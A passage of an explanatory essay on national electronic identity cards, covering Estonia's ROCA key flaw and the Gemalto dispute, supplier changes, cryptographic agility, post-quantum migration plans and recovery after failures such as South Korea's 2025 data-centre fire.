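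About a month later, the board filed a much smaller claim of about €300,000, this time for Gemalto's failure to warn it about ROCA (ERR News, *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*).

In a press release, Gemalto (2018) denied breaching the contract, said the board had abruptly broken off settlement talks, and called the sum "totally out of proportion" to what the board had proposed in those talks. Gemalto then filed its own action against the board, according to ERR News' *Former ID card manufacturer Gemalto files against PPA*.

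The two sides settled in February 2021, by which time Thales owned Gemalto. The company agreed to pay €2.2 million, less than 1.5 percent of the board's claim. Even if the whole settlement had been for the keys, it would have come to about €30 per card.

The evidence supports the board's account. In its public denials, Gemalto gave no other explanation for identical keys on different people's cards, and it is hard to think of one. It is less clear that the breach justified a claim of €152 million, since nobody could show that it had harmed any cardholder. Because the case was settled, no court decided the legal question, and there is no ruling to deter other card makers from doing the same.

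The board's reliance on Gemalto complicated their dispute throughout. When the board made its accusation public in May 2018, Gemalto still had seven months of cards to produce, and nobody else was ready to make them. In September, the board presented the new card from Gemalto's successor and went to court in the same week. The timing may be a coincidence, but a buyer can sue its supplier more comfortably once it has another source of cards.

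In a report that reached parliament in 2022, India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found that the authority that runs Aadhaar had not penalized the suppliers of its biometric systems when their performance fell short. The authority also did not supply files on how it had selected contractors. Estonia recovered little money, but it published the breach, the number of cards and its demand for payment. In India, without the selection files, outsiders cannot tell whether the authority did not penalize its suppliers because it could not replace them or because it managed its contracts badly.

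Replacing a biometric supplier may well be harder than replacing a card maker. A new card maker can replace the old company's cards as they expire, but a new matching program would have to process more than a billion people's stored fingerprints before it could take over.

### The changeover of November 2025

In November 2025 Estonia changed its card maker and its trust service provider at the same time. It had signed contracts with the new suppliers, Thales and Zetes, in spring 2024, about a year and a half before the first card. The gap was similar for Oberthur. Idemia, the previous card maker, made cards for almost seven years under a contract originally set for five.

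Estonia evidently did not have to pay a premium to change suppliers, so the price does not suggest lock-in. Valga Municipality's *PPA to start issuing new-look ID cards in mid-November* put the expected cost of both contracts at €54 million over eight years, or about €6.75 million a year. Oberthur's contract had cost about €8 million a year and did not include the certificates. The comparison is rough, because the contracts may differ in other ways and Biometric Update's *Estonia picks Zetes as digital ID electronic certificate provider* gives the length of the Zetes contract as ten years, not eight.

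Most of the work of switching suppliers fell on organisations that had signed neither contract. If a bank's server recognises only certificates from SK ID Solutions, it will reject a genuine card with a Zetes certificate. The server also needs the address of Zetes's status service, and its software must be able to communicate with the new chip. RIA (2025) therefore warned on 30 October that the new cards would not work electronically with any service that had not updated its systems by 14 November. Even shops that used the ID card as a loyalty card had to make changes. Zetes had become a qualified provider only on 20 October, which left less than four weeks for final checks against its live systems, although test cards were also available.

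Officials had also been nervous about this in 2018. Because so many online services used the card, Arm would not promise a smooth transition to Oberthur's version, according to ERR News' *Introduction of new ID cards may cause problems with e-services*. Card changes also required work when the supplier stayed the same. Idemia moved to a new chip platform in July 2025, four months before it handed over to Thales, according to a notice for developers on ID.ee.

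Notaries could not use the new card to sign documents in their own information system, and getting into it took a long configuration session with IT support. The Chamber of Notaries also complained of problems with the population register and demanded an immediate solution, according to Baltic News' *Estonia’s new ID cards a major headache for notaries*. A notice on ID.ee warned that the new cards did not work with other countries' online services.

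In February 2026 a Windows update stopped Estonia's signing program from detecting the Thales cards on some computers, until Microsoft released a fix two weeks later. RIA reported in *The latest Windows 11 feature update causes issues* (2026) that the cards kept working normally at services that used Web eID, common software for logging in and signing on websites. Services that had built their own connection to the card had problems.

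These problems were a nuisance but did not cause a national lockout, and the old cards kept working throughout. But Estonia hasn't finished leaving its former certificate provider. SK ID Solutions' *From Estonia to Europe* (2025) reports that the company will keep validating 2.8 million certificates until they expire in November 2030. At two per card, that is about 1.4 million documents. The company also still runs Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, which had about 222,000 and 785,000 users in Estonia in April 2026, according to ID.ee's *Implementation of ID-card*.

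Mobile-ID is the closest Estonia has come to real lock-in, because the country was free to change supplier but had no alternative ready. In December 2021 the authorities abandoned a tender for a replacement because the only bid left in the final round, from a Belgian company, did not meet their expectations. The Mobile-ID contract was due to end the following July, so RIA signed a new five-year contract with SK ID Solutions for the existing service. A RIA official explained that nobody could develop a new solution in six months, as Biometric Update's *Estonia signs SK ID as mobile digital ID provider* reported.

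### Ways to loosen the dependence

Open standards are the main reason the 2025 changeover was possible. Estonia's certificates follow an international format that browsers and servers already support, so a Belgian company could take over from an Estonian one without anyone inventing a new kind of login. But a standard covers only what its drafters specified, and the notaries' trouble was presumably in the parts that differed from card to card. Standards also do not guarantee quality, since the ROCA keys and the keys generated outside the chip were both in correctly formatted certificates.

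Open-source platforms go further by making the software free to use and change. The best known is MOSIP, a system for enrolment and identity registers that began at a university institute in Bangalore and that several countries have adopted. A government that uses it can replace the company that maintains its register with another that works on the same code. It still has to buy scanners, cards and, usually, fingerprint-matching software. These often come from established suppliers, and Zetes is an accredited MOSIP partner. A serious flaw in MOSIP could also affect every country that runs it. Because the code is open, more people could find such a flaw before attackers do, provided they examine it.

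A country could buy from two suppliers at once. Estonia now does this with certificates, though only because the old certificates take years to expire. An outage at one company affects only some cardholders, but an attacker could forge certificates by taking over either company. Two card makers would help against a flaw like ROCA only if they used different chips and different code, which the state would have to check. A more basic difficulty is that a small country may struggle to attract even one good bid, as the failed Mobile-ID tender suggests.

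Exit clauses oblige a departing supplier to hand over records, support its old products and cooperate with its successor. They are easy to write and worth having, but hard to enforce. Estonia's contract with Gemalto required keys to stay on the chip and required prompt warnings, yet the state spent more than two years in court to recover a small fraction of its claim. A clause also cannot make a supplier do the impossible, such as renew the certification of an old chip that no longer meets the rules. A clause that let the state leave if its supplier changed hands would have applied when Gemalto bought Trüb, but Estonia would have needed another company ready to make the cards in order to use it.

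Access to source code might have let a buyer's own experts spot the ROCA flaw, but Infineon's prime-generating method had passed certification, so they could also have missed it. Access is even less useful against a contractor that breaks the rules at its own facility, because the machines may run different code from the code the state inspects. Reviewing the code also requires experts, and Parsovs believes that only a handful of people fully understand the Estonian card and its ecosystem, and that they are busy keeping it running. Changing suppliers does not reduce the state's dependence on these few people.

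Parsovs would prefer a design that stays secure even if the manufacturer is malicious. One possibility is threshold cryptography, in which several parties each hold a share of a private key and no one ever has the whole key. He acknowledges that this needs much more research before it could work for national cards. When Harrik's article appeared in 2021, Parsovs also thought that nothing fundamental had changed in production to prevent a repeat. Arm answered that any change to the system also affects users, so the authority has to weigh security against comfort.

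In the meantime, a state can at least run statistical tests on the public keys in every batch of new cards before issuing them. Outsiders found both the ROCA flaw and the keys made outside the chip through similar analysis, without the manufacturers' help. Such testing has mattered more since Estonia restricted its public directory in 2017, because independent researchers can no longer collect keys as easily. The tests would not detect good keys generated outside the chip by a program that reproduced the statistical patterns of the chip's own keys. They also could not show whether someone had kept a copy of a key.

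## Changing the cryptography of cards already in use

Estonia ended the ROCA crisis without printing new cards by switching the chips already in use from RSA to another kind of key. This is an example of cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm or key type across a working system without rebuilding it. The new key is useful only if every system that handles the card's signatures also supports that kind of key.

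### Six layers with different owners

Leena's login depends on six layers, and a change of algorithm has to reach all of them.

| Layer | What has to change | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | It must compute with the new algorithm and generate keys for it | Chip maker |
| Card application (the program on the chip that manages the keys and PINs) | It must make the new keys usable from outside | Card maker |
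| Certificate | It must contain the new kind of public key | Trust service provider |
| Software on Leena's computer | Drivers, browser and signing program must work with the new keys | The state, Microsoft, Apple, browser makers |
| Relying services | Every server must be able to check the new signatures | Thousands of offices and companies |
| Legal list of accepted algorithms | Regulators must accept the algorithm and the chip that runs it | EU and national authorities |

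The change takes as long as its slowest layer. If five layers are ready in two months but the tax office needs eighteen, a cardholder can't file a return with her new key until month eighteen. Services also have to accept both old and new keys before the first card switches, because anyone whose card changes before the tax office's server does will be locked out.

Legal requirements can block a change that works technically. Riigi Infosüsteemi Amet explains that Estonian law treats a digital signature as equivalent to the EU's qualified electronic signature, so a card can't produce one unless its chip meets EU rules. The digi-ID cards that stop working in December 2026 have no known fault, but the supplier could not renew their certification.

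### Eight weeks in 2017

The RSA keys were weak because of how the chip picked its prime numbers. Cybernetica considered keeping RSA with keys of another length, but the chip couldn't generate 3072-bit keys. Loading sound keys from outside was not an option either, because legally binding signatures require keys made on the chip. But the chip also had a separate library for elliptic-curve cryptography.

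In an elliptic-curve key pair, the private key is a random number. The public key is a point on a curve, which the chip finds by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. This calculation is quick, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the private key from the public key on the large standard curves. The chip does not need to find primes, so Infineon's shortcut did not affect these keys.

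Cybernetica chose P-384, a curve standardised by NIST, mainly because operating systems and applications supported it. Cybernetica judged some other curves more secure, but software makers had been slow to adopt them, so the options were already limited before anyone considered the card itself.

Two earlier decisions also helped Estonia. Mobile-ID had moved to elliptic curves some years before, so most signing software could handle them. Estonia already had a system for updating cards over the internet because the authorities had once needed to replace wrongly coded certificates. RIA described this remote updating as unique to Estonia. The system's main weakness was that it couldn't update so many cards at once.

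The update came out eight weeks after the researchers' message. According to Cybernetica, devising the plan took little time, partly because there were hardly any alternatives. Most of the eight weeks went on writing and testing the card application and the software for people's computers, reworking the update system, and adapting the relying services. Almost none of the time went on the chip itself. The developers also had to build a new way of encrypting files, because elliptic curves can't encrypt a file's key directly as RSA can. Some services turned out to use the card in ways that worked only with RSA. Postimees' *E-scare cure found in weeks* reported that RIA gave the first test cards mainly to banks so that they could rework their services.

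Contracts that people had signed with the old keys stayed valid. Estonian digital signatures carry a time stamp, which can prove that someone signed before the flaw became known. Without time stamps, anyone could have disowned an old contract by claiming that a forger had since worked out the key.

RIA concluded that Estonia would have fared much worse if the firmware had not contained several cryptographic libraries. The only remedy would have been new cards, which were at least a year away. In the meantime, the government would have had to either leave the weak certificates on or switch them off. Cybernetica expected that a shutdown would have pushed services towards less secure substitutes.

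### A second library from the same chip maker

The repair depended on the elliptic-curve code being sound. If that code also came from Infineon, as seems likely, it was probably flawed too. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that recovers a private key by measuring an Infineon chip while it signs with an elliptic-curve key. This is a side-channel attack, which exploits the chip's physical behaviour rather than a weakness in the mathematics.

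NinjaLab estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years, in chips and code that went through about 80 certification evaluations, according to a passage quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *yubikey side channel attack* (2024). ROCA had already shown that certifiers could miss a flaw in one Infineon library, and EUCLEAK showed that they could also miss one in the library people were using to replace it.

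NinjaLab listed electronic passports among the products that contain such chips, but had not tested any. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, Germany's federal office for information security, the BSI, investigated and concluded that German identity cards, passports and residence permits were not vulnerable, although Infineon chips of the affected series had gone into identity cards between 2013 and 2020. The heise online article *EUCLEAK* reported that some other BSI-certified products did have the flaw, and that their makers had to update the software and have the products recertified. The Austrian signature card that lost its official status in 2025 is the clearest published case of harm to a government-recognised credential.

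The Estonian cards that switched to elliptic curves in 2017 had probably all expired by about the end of 2023, months before Roche published EUCLEAK. They may have had the flaw the whole time. The switch was still an improvement, because ROCA let a stranger attack any cardholder using only a public key, while EUCLEAK requires the card itself, expensive equipment and considerable skill. On an Estonian card the attacker would also need the PIN, because the chip doesn't sign without it. Someone with both the card and the PIN can already impersonate the owner, so the attack would add only a copy that still worked after the owner got the card back.

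A second library from the same maker is therefore not a fully independent backup. It helped in 2017 because the two flaws were of different kinds. A fault in something both libraries used, such as the chip's random number generator, would have weakened both sets of keys.

### From 896 bits to a card's key

In September 2026 the public record for factoring an RSA number was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, factored an 862-bit number. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, credits Devin with helping, but Scientific American reported that Lu seemingly used no AI. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced the second record, saying he had factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's Claude. Neither record involved new mathematics. For the second, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors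 (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*.

Estonia's faulty cards used 2048-bit keys, still a common size for RSA. The work needed to break an RSA key grows much faster than the key's length. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work to break as an 896-bit key. If the 896-bit key takes 30 GPU-years, the 2048-bit key would take about a trillion, or about a million years on a million GPUs. This is a rough extrapolation, and real hardware would run short of memory long before then, but even a thousandfold error would not make the attack practical.

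Estonia's current cards use elliptic curves, so factoring records don't measure their strength. Cryptographers compare different kinds of key in "bits of security", where each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit RSA key at about 74 bits. On the usual scale, 2048-bit RSA has about 112 bits and the elliptic curve P-384 has 192.

A country that still has 1024-bit RSA keys anywhere in its identity system should replace them now. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found ways to factor these keys and forge signatures with less computation. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes another forgery method that is practical at 1024 bits and lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses.

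These records are little help in judging the danger Estonia faced in 2017. *Breaking the Estonian ID* (Svenda, 2025), a talk by one of ROCA's discoverers, estimates that breaking a properly random 2048-bit key would take about 6.4 quadrillion years on one rented processor core, while breaking one of the same length from Infineon's library would take 140 years. A flaw like this can be discovered without a run of new records beforehand.

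### The findings of late 2026

AI companies reported two sets of findings within a week, and the public easily confused them. On Monday 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed for the quantum era. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to the same standards, citing private disclosures by AI companies about some of the cryptography now in use.

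In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had independently discovered flaws in the mathematics behind part of today's internet encryption. The companies said that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's new standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's earlier papers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

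CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken them or break them. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and P-384 might remain usable for a while. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his reasoning alongside a blunter warning from Cloudflare's head, Matthew Prince, to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

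If Valsorda is right, Estonia's choice of P-384 in 2017 has given it some extra time, although Cybernetica chose the curve for its software support. Liis Valk of the police board said in December that issued cards remain secure and valid until they expire, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026). She may well be right, but outsiders cannot check this while the findings are secret, much as they could not in October 2017.

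### Plans for quantum-resistant documents

A large enough quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones for both RSA and elliptic curves. No such machine exists, and *Is RSA broken?* reports that the largest number the standard quantum method has factored is 21. NIST has standardised replacements that use different mathematics. The most important for an identity card is ML-DSA, which makes signatures. Another, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key.

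Deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography range from 2027 to 2035 (Robinson, 2026, *Post-quantum deadlines scatter from 2027 to 2035*). NIST will deprecate 2048-bit RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. A 2026 executive order moved the deadline for US federal systems from 2035 to 2030, and new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). These rules don't bind other countries, but they influence what chip and software makers build, and identity systems elsewhere depend on the same makers.

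Estonia's police board expects to be ready to move its cards to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2030. Justice minister Liisa Pakosta said the government would discuss how much extra money a faster move would need. Elsewhere in Europe, the work is still limited to research and first products. The German company Giesecke+Devrient is putting quantum-resistant protocols into identity chips as part of an EU research project, according to Jadhav (2026), in *G+D advances post-quantum identity cards through EU research project*.

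It is unclear how much Estonia's newest cards will help. Thales' *Estonia raises the bar for secure digital identity in Europe* says that the authorities can update issued cards remotely if new threats emerge, without replacing the card. Yet the police board says it is preparing to introduce new chips. These statements are compatible, because a remote update can repair the card application or switch to an algorithm that the chip can already run, as in 2017. But ML-DSA's smallest signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384, and a chip designed for the older algorithms may lack the memory or speed to run it. Thales has not publicly promised that today's cards will be able to do so.

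Apps are easier to change than cards. MojeID, a Czech digital identity service, has already added post-quantum protection to its service and mobile app, according to *MojeID introduces post‑quantum digital identity security, with more to come* (Liang, 2026). Users can install a new version of an app in a minute, although the relying services and the legal list still have to be updated.

The Unique Identification Authority of India, which operates Aadhaar, has published much less. In October 2025 it announced a review called Aadhaar Vision 2032 and appointed an expert committee. Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI initiates Technological and Strategic Review* (2025) lists quantum computing, advanced encryption, AI and blockchain among the technologies that the framework will use, but gives no algorithm or date for a migration. Aadhaar should be easier to migrate because residents who authenticate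 with a fingerprint don't carry a private key, so most of the change would happen in servers and scanners. Its data would be harder to protect because residents can't replace a fingerprint the way an Estonian can replace a key, and a fingerprint intercepted in encrypted form today will still be useful if someone manages to decrypt it in twenty years.

### Mosca's inequality for a five-year card

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether a migration will finish in time. Let *X* be the number of years for which something needs protection, *Y* the number of years the migration takes, and *Z* the number of years until someone can break the old algorithm. If

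*X* + *Y* > *Z*

then the migration is too late, because the last things that people protected with the old algorithm will still need protection when it breaks.

For an Estonian card, *X* is five years, because a card issued on the last day the old algorithm is in use stays valid that long. If the police board issues its last elliptic-curve card at the end of 2030, *Y*, counted from December 2026, is four years. Together they make nine years, so P-384 has to stay secure until the end of 2035. If it were broken in 2032, most of the country would still be carrying old cards.

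A state can't do much about *Z*, but it can shorten the other two terms. The last two rows of the table assume a recall that takes one year and a remote update that takes two years to prepare and six months to reach everyone.

| Plan | *X* | *Y* | The old algorithm must hold until |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips by the end of 2030, old cards run until they expire | 5 | 4 | End of 2035 |
| New chips by the end of 2030, then a recall of old cards | 1 | 4 | End of 2031 |
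| Remote update of issued cards | 0.5 | 2 | Middle of 2029 |

The recall would heavily strain the police offices, whose staff shortage already worried Cybernetica in 2017. The remote update would work only if the chips can run the new algorithm. That ability would save roughly six and a half years, the difference between the first and last rows, which is a good reason to ask for it in the next tender.

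For encrypted files, *X* depends on how long the contents must stay private, not on when the card expires. If a medical file has to stay private for 30 years, the sum in the first plan is 34 years, and replacing the card doesn't protect copies that someone has already made. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Logins don't have this problem, since forging a login from 2027 is of no use in 2036. Encryption should therefore be changed first, even though most discussion of identity cards concerns logins and signatures.

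Replacing the trust service provider's signing key is also urgent. An attacker who computed the old key could make a certificate in anyone's name, including people with new quantum-resistant cards, and it would work at every service that still trusted that key. Even after the cards are migrated, this danger remains until services stop accepting the old key.

The weak point of the inequality is *Z*. Forecasts usually derive it from the progress of quantum computers, which companies announce and researchers can follow. The findings of December 2026 came from mathematics, apparently without a quantum computer, and the public learned of them only after the companies had told the government. For some algorithms, *Z* may already be much shorter than anyone outside the companies and the government knows. The inequality is still useful for comparing plans, because a plan with a smaller *X* + *Y*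 is safer whatever *Z* is.

### The price of agility

Agility has risks. Every extra algorithm on a chip adds code in which programmers can make mistakes that certifiers miss, as happened with both of Infineon's libraries. A service that accepts two algorithms is only as strong as the weaker one, because an attacker can choose which to attack. Whoever controls the remote update can change the software on every card in the country, so a stolen update key or a mistake in an update could do more harm than the flaw the update was supposed to fix.

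The new algorithms might also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 its researchers used Claude to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme that no production system used. After its November result on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind them over the long run, according to Otto. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the NSA's advice to move quickly surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), was more hopeful in July, saying that if AI is going to become good at breaking codes, the best time is while the world is still choosing new ones.

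Doubts about the new algorithms are an argument for agility, since a country whose cards can use only ML-DSA will be stuck if ML-DSA fails. The worry about complexity is better founded, but it applies mainly to designs in which cards and services support many algorithms indefinitely and negotiate between them at each login. Estonia did something simpler in 2017, when it switched cards to a spare library that was already on the chip but unused. Each converted card used one algorithm, and the state suspended the old certificates, so an attacker could no longer choose the weak algorithm at any service that checked certificates properly.

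A cautious country can also use an old and a new algorithm together for a few years. *Toppan develops post-quantum smart card for government, healthcare IDs* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a card that has post-quantum algorithms alongside RSA and elliptic curves to ease migration. The trade-off is the same as with several certificate providers. Accepting either signature keeps old services working but lets a forger succeed by breaking only one algorithm. Requiring both prevents this, but locks Leena out if either one fails. For legally binding signatures, which can commit her to a loan or the sale of a house, requiring both seems worth the occasional lockout.

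The risk from the update channel is harder to deal with, because a channel that can replace the cryptography on a card can also replace it with something worse. A state can require two separate organisations to approve every update and can test each update on a small batch of cards first. These measures would catch many honest mistakes but wouldn't make the channel harmless. Removing the channel would make malicious updates impossible, but everyone would then need a new card when the next flaw was found.

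## Recovering after a failure

How hard it is to recover depends on what the failure damaged. After a power cut, engineers restore the service, and everyone who relies on it can log in again at once. If a flaw weakens the cards, the state has to reach every holder to replace their credentials. Estonia needed eight weeks to prepare its switch to elliptic-curve keys, and cardholders then took another five months to finish renewing their cards.

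If someone has already used Leena's identity, a new card is not enough. Her bank has to cancel the fraudulent loan, a hospital may have to remove a stranger's results from her file, and both will want evidence that she wasn't the person who logged in. She may have no such evidence, because a forged login looks like an ordinary one in the log.

### Keys, numbers and fingerprints

| What someone has copied | What can replace it | Who has to act | When the old copy stops working |
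|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | A new key pair and certificate | The holder and the trust service provider | When services see that the old certificate is off |
| Identity number | A new number | The register and every service that files the person under the old one | When the last service has changed its files |
| Fingerprint or face | Nothing, or at most another finger | Nobody can replace it | Never |

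A key is easy to replace because relying services file Leena's records under her identity number, not her key. The new certificate ties her new key to the same number, so her tax record and medical file stay as they were.

Changing a person's identity number takes a lot of work. If twenty services hold records under the old number, all twenty have to update them. The register also has to record that the old and new numbers belong to the same person, or that person could lose their pension history. Estonia's identity numbers are public and rarely need changing, but a country whose offices treat the number as a password might have to change numbers after every leak.

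People can't replace a fingerprint that has been copied. They can enrol a different finger, but they have at most ten fingers and one face. The state can make a copy less useful to an impersonator, for example by adding a better liveness check or also requiring a card.

### Suspension and revocation in Estonia

Leena's tax office rejects both suspended and revoked certificates. The only difference is that the provider can reactivate a suspended one.

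Suspension suits people who aren't sure what has happened to their card. ID.ee advises anyone who can't find their card to consider first whether they left it somewhere unusual, and to act according to how sure they are that someone stole it. Slovakia has been stricter. The European Commission's *SK eID Notification Form* says that the authorities there revoke lost and stolen cards immediately, "without possibility of reactivation". This is inconvenient for people who later find their cards, but it prevents a thief from persuading a helpline to reactivate a stolen one.

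The mass suspension of November 2017 was meant instead to shut out attackers at once while still letting owners get new keys and certificates for the same card. Nobody intended to reactivate the weak certificates. According to RIA's *ID-cards affected by the security risk can be renewed from November*, the original plan let people renew from home until the end of December, and only at police service points from January to March. The authorities later extended home renewal to 31 March 2018 and revoked the remaining weak certificates the next day.

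Even institutions that had to explain the difference between suspending and revoking certificates confused the two. *Eight steps to renew ID-card certificates* (2017), a customer notice from the Estonian bank SEB, first says that the state will suspend the certificates and in the next sentence calls them revoked. A customer who took the second word literally might have concluded that the card was permanently unusable.

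Health minister Jevgeni Ossinovski said officials had spent two months making sure health and social services could run without the certificates, though he expected some trouble in hospitals, IT Pro reported. People could still collect prescriptions at a pharmacy by showing the physical card.

RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that owners had renewed 494,000 cards by the end of March, and that the authorities revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 cards on 1 April.

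Together these total more than the 760,000 cards suspended in November, probably because some people renewed before the suspension. AFP's *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk* (2017) reported that about 40,000 people had renewed by the evening of 2 November, which fits the original count of about 800,000 faulty cards.

### Slovakia revoked, and Spain deactivated

Slovakia and Spain had the same faulty library in their cards, and both switched off the certificates before they had a remedy to offer.

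| Country | Switched off | Cards or holders concerned | Form | How people got new certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 30 October 2017 | About 300,000 holders | Revocation | Planned for about a month later |
| Estonia | 3 November 2017 | 760,000 cards | Suspension, then revocation on 1 April 2018 | From home or at police points, from 31 October |
| Spain | Early November 2017 | Disputed | "Deactivation" | At document offices, by 1 December |

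The Slovak interior ministry at first played the problem down. It then announced that it would shut every service that needed an electronic signature from an identity card and upgrade the certificates within days, according to Radio Slovakia International's *Interior Ministry shuts down e-Signature system*. By 25 October the expected wait had grown to five weeks, The Slovak Spectator (2017) reported. The government portal slovensko.sk lists several collective revocations, including the one on 30 October and another in August 2021 that covered cards whose chips had reached the end of their certification.

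Spain's step was closer to a suspension. *Electronic DNIs disabled due to failures in their digital signature* (2017), a notice from INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute, says the authorities had "deactivated indefinitely" the certificates on cards issued since April 2015. An update of 1 December says the cards were active again and holders could renew the certificate at a document office without an appointment. It is unclear whether the weak certificates worked again before they were renewed. If they did, anyone who didn't visit an office was vulnerable again.

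Estimates of how many Spaniards were at risk varied widely. The newspaper El Correo estimated that more than 17 million cards could have the flaw. *La policía desactiva la firma digital del DNI por fallos de seguridad* (Bengoa, 2017) reports that police sources called the share "residual", because a card was exposed only if its owner had activated the chip and used it. They also called the vulnerability theoretical and said that nobody had warned them about it. Both estimates may be right, since El Correo counted cards and the police counted people who had used the chip.

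Spain and Slovakia could act before they had a repair because a month without the chip was tolerable and a visit to an office was an acceptable remedy. Slovakia's 300,000 holders were about one in eighteen of its people, and few Spaniards used the chip. Estonia, however, had suspended the cards of more than half its population, and its hospitals and tax board depended on them.

### Why the old signatures stayed valid

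Suspending a certificate stops new logins and signatures, but Leena may have signed an employment contract two years earlier with a key that strangers can now calculate. The contract's time stamp protects it. When she signs, her software sends a short digest of the signed file to a separate service, which adds the date and time, signs the result with its own key and sends it back.

A court examining the contract in 2018 can then check that the signature matches her old public key, that her certificate was valid on the stamped date, and that the stamp is genuine. A forger who calculated her private key in December 2017 could produce a signature that passes the first check. To pass the other two, he would need a stamp dated before the suspension, which he couldn't forge without also breaking the time-stamping service. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* attributes this protection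 to the legal rules for digital signatures, which had required time stamps from the start.

A time stamp proves when someone signed a document, but not who. If an attacker had discovered the flaw independently in 2016 and forged a contract that year, the contract would have a genuine time stamp. The validity of the old signatures therefore depends on the assumption that nobody else found the flaw before the researchers published it. If a cardholder denied signing, a court would have to look at other evidence.

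### How fast 760,000 cards can change

By 8 December 2017, 35 days after the suspension, cardholders had renewed about 330,000 cards, or roughly 9,400 a day. At that pace all 760,000 would have taken

760,000 ÷ 9,400 ≈ 81 days,

and the last card would have come in around 23 January 2018. What happened was quite different. Over the next 113 days people renewed only about 164,000 more, some 1,450 a day.

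The pace fell because fewer people were left who wanted to renew. RIA counted 520,000 cards that had been used electronically in the past year, and most of the unrenewed cards had gone unused online for at least that long. The 494,000 renewals were equal to 95% of the number of cards in use. At the early pace, 520,000 renewals would have taken about 55 days, until the end of December. Renewals continued for longer than that, probably because frequent users renewed first, leaving people who log in a few times a year. About 30,000 cards that had been in use were never renewed.

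The early average is also a poor measure of the system's capacity. If the 330,000 includes AFP's 40,000 early renewals, the rate without them falls to about 8,300 a day. The first days were slower than the average suggests, since the police board "immediately experienced several technical problems" when mass renewal began on 31 October, according to RIA. In response, the board extended its opening hours and set up weekend service points in shopping centres.

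Estonia has not published how many people renewed from home, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly how much staff time remote renewal saved. If all 494,000 renewals had taken ten minutes each at a police desk, they would have used roughly 82,000 hours, or 100 clerks working full time for about 20 weeks. This estimate assumes that clerks could have repaired the existing chips at the desk, since making new cards would have taken far longer.

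Cybernetica afterwards advised expanding the capacity for both remote updates and physical replacement, and paying identity providers in advance to be ready to act in an emergency. This is sensible but hard to defend in a budget, because the extra capacity goes unused in a normal year.

### The South Korean fire

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that ran much of the South Korean government's IT. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and operators shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). No attacker was involved. Officials later raised the total number of affected systems from 647 to 709.

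The mobile identity card was working again by 10 p.m. on Sunday, about two days after the fire, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea gradually brings digital government services back online after fire*. It was evidently among the systems that operators had switched off, since officials expected the systems destroyed in the fire to take at least two weeks to rebuild at another site.

The ordinary resident registration card took longer to recover. On Monday, people still couldn't use it online to open a bank account or obtain a certificate, and bank tellers had to check identities by calling an automated government phone line. The Korea Times' *Gov't data disruptions hit Korea's financial services ahead of Chuseok holiday* also reports that banks accepted driving licences, passports and mobile identity cards issued before the fire, and that one banking official thought the inconvenience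 was limited. Banks could keep serving customers while the central check was down because clerks could inspect several kinds of document by eye.

Replacing a credential took even longer. The government had resumed issuing resident cards with chips by 29 October, according to Asia Business Daily's *Over 80% of All Government IT Systems Restored After Outage*. Someone who lost a chip card the day after the fire might have waited a month for a new one, while people with a working mobile card had been using theirs since the first weekend. All 709 systems were running again on 30 December, 95 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

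Only 28 of the 647 systems had standby servers ready to take over, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). The fire also destroyed G-Drive, where about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies kept work files. Those files are lost because G-Drive's storage was too large and slow for an outside backup. If the only copy of the resident register had been in that room, the government would have had to enrol the population again.

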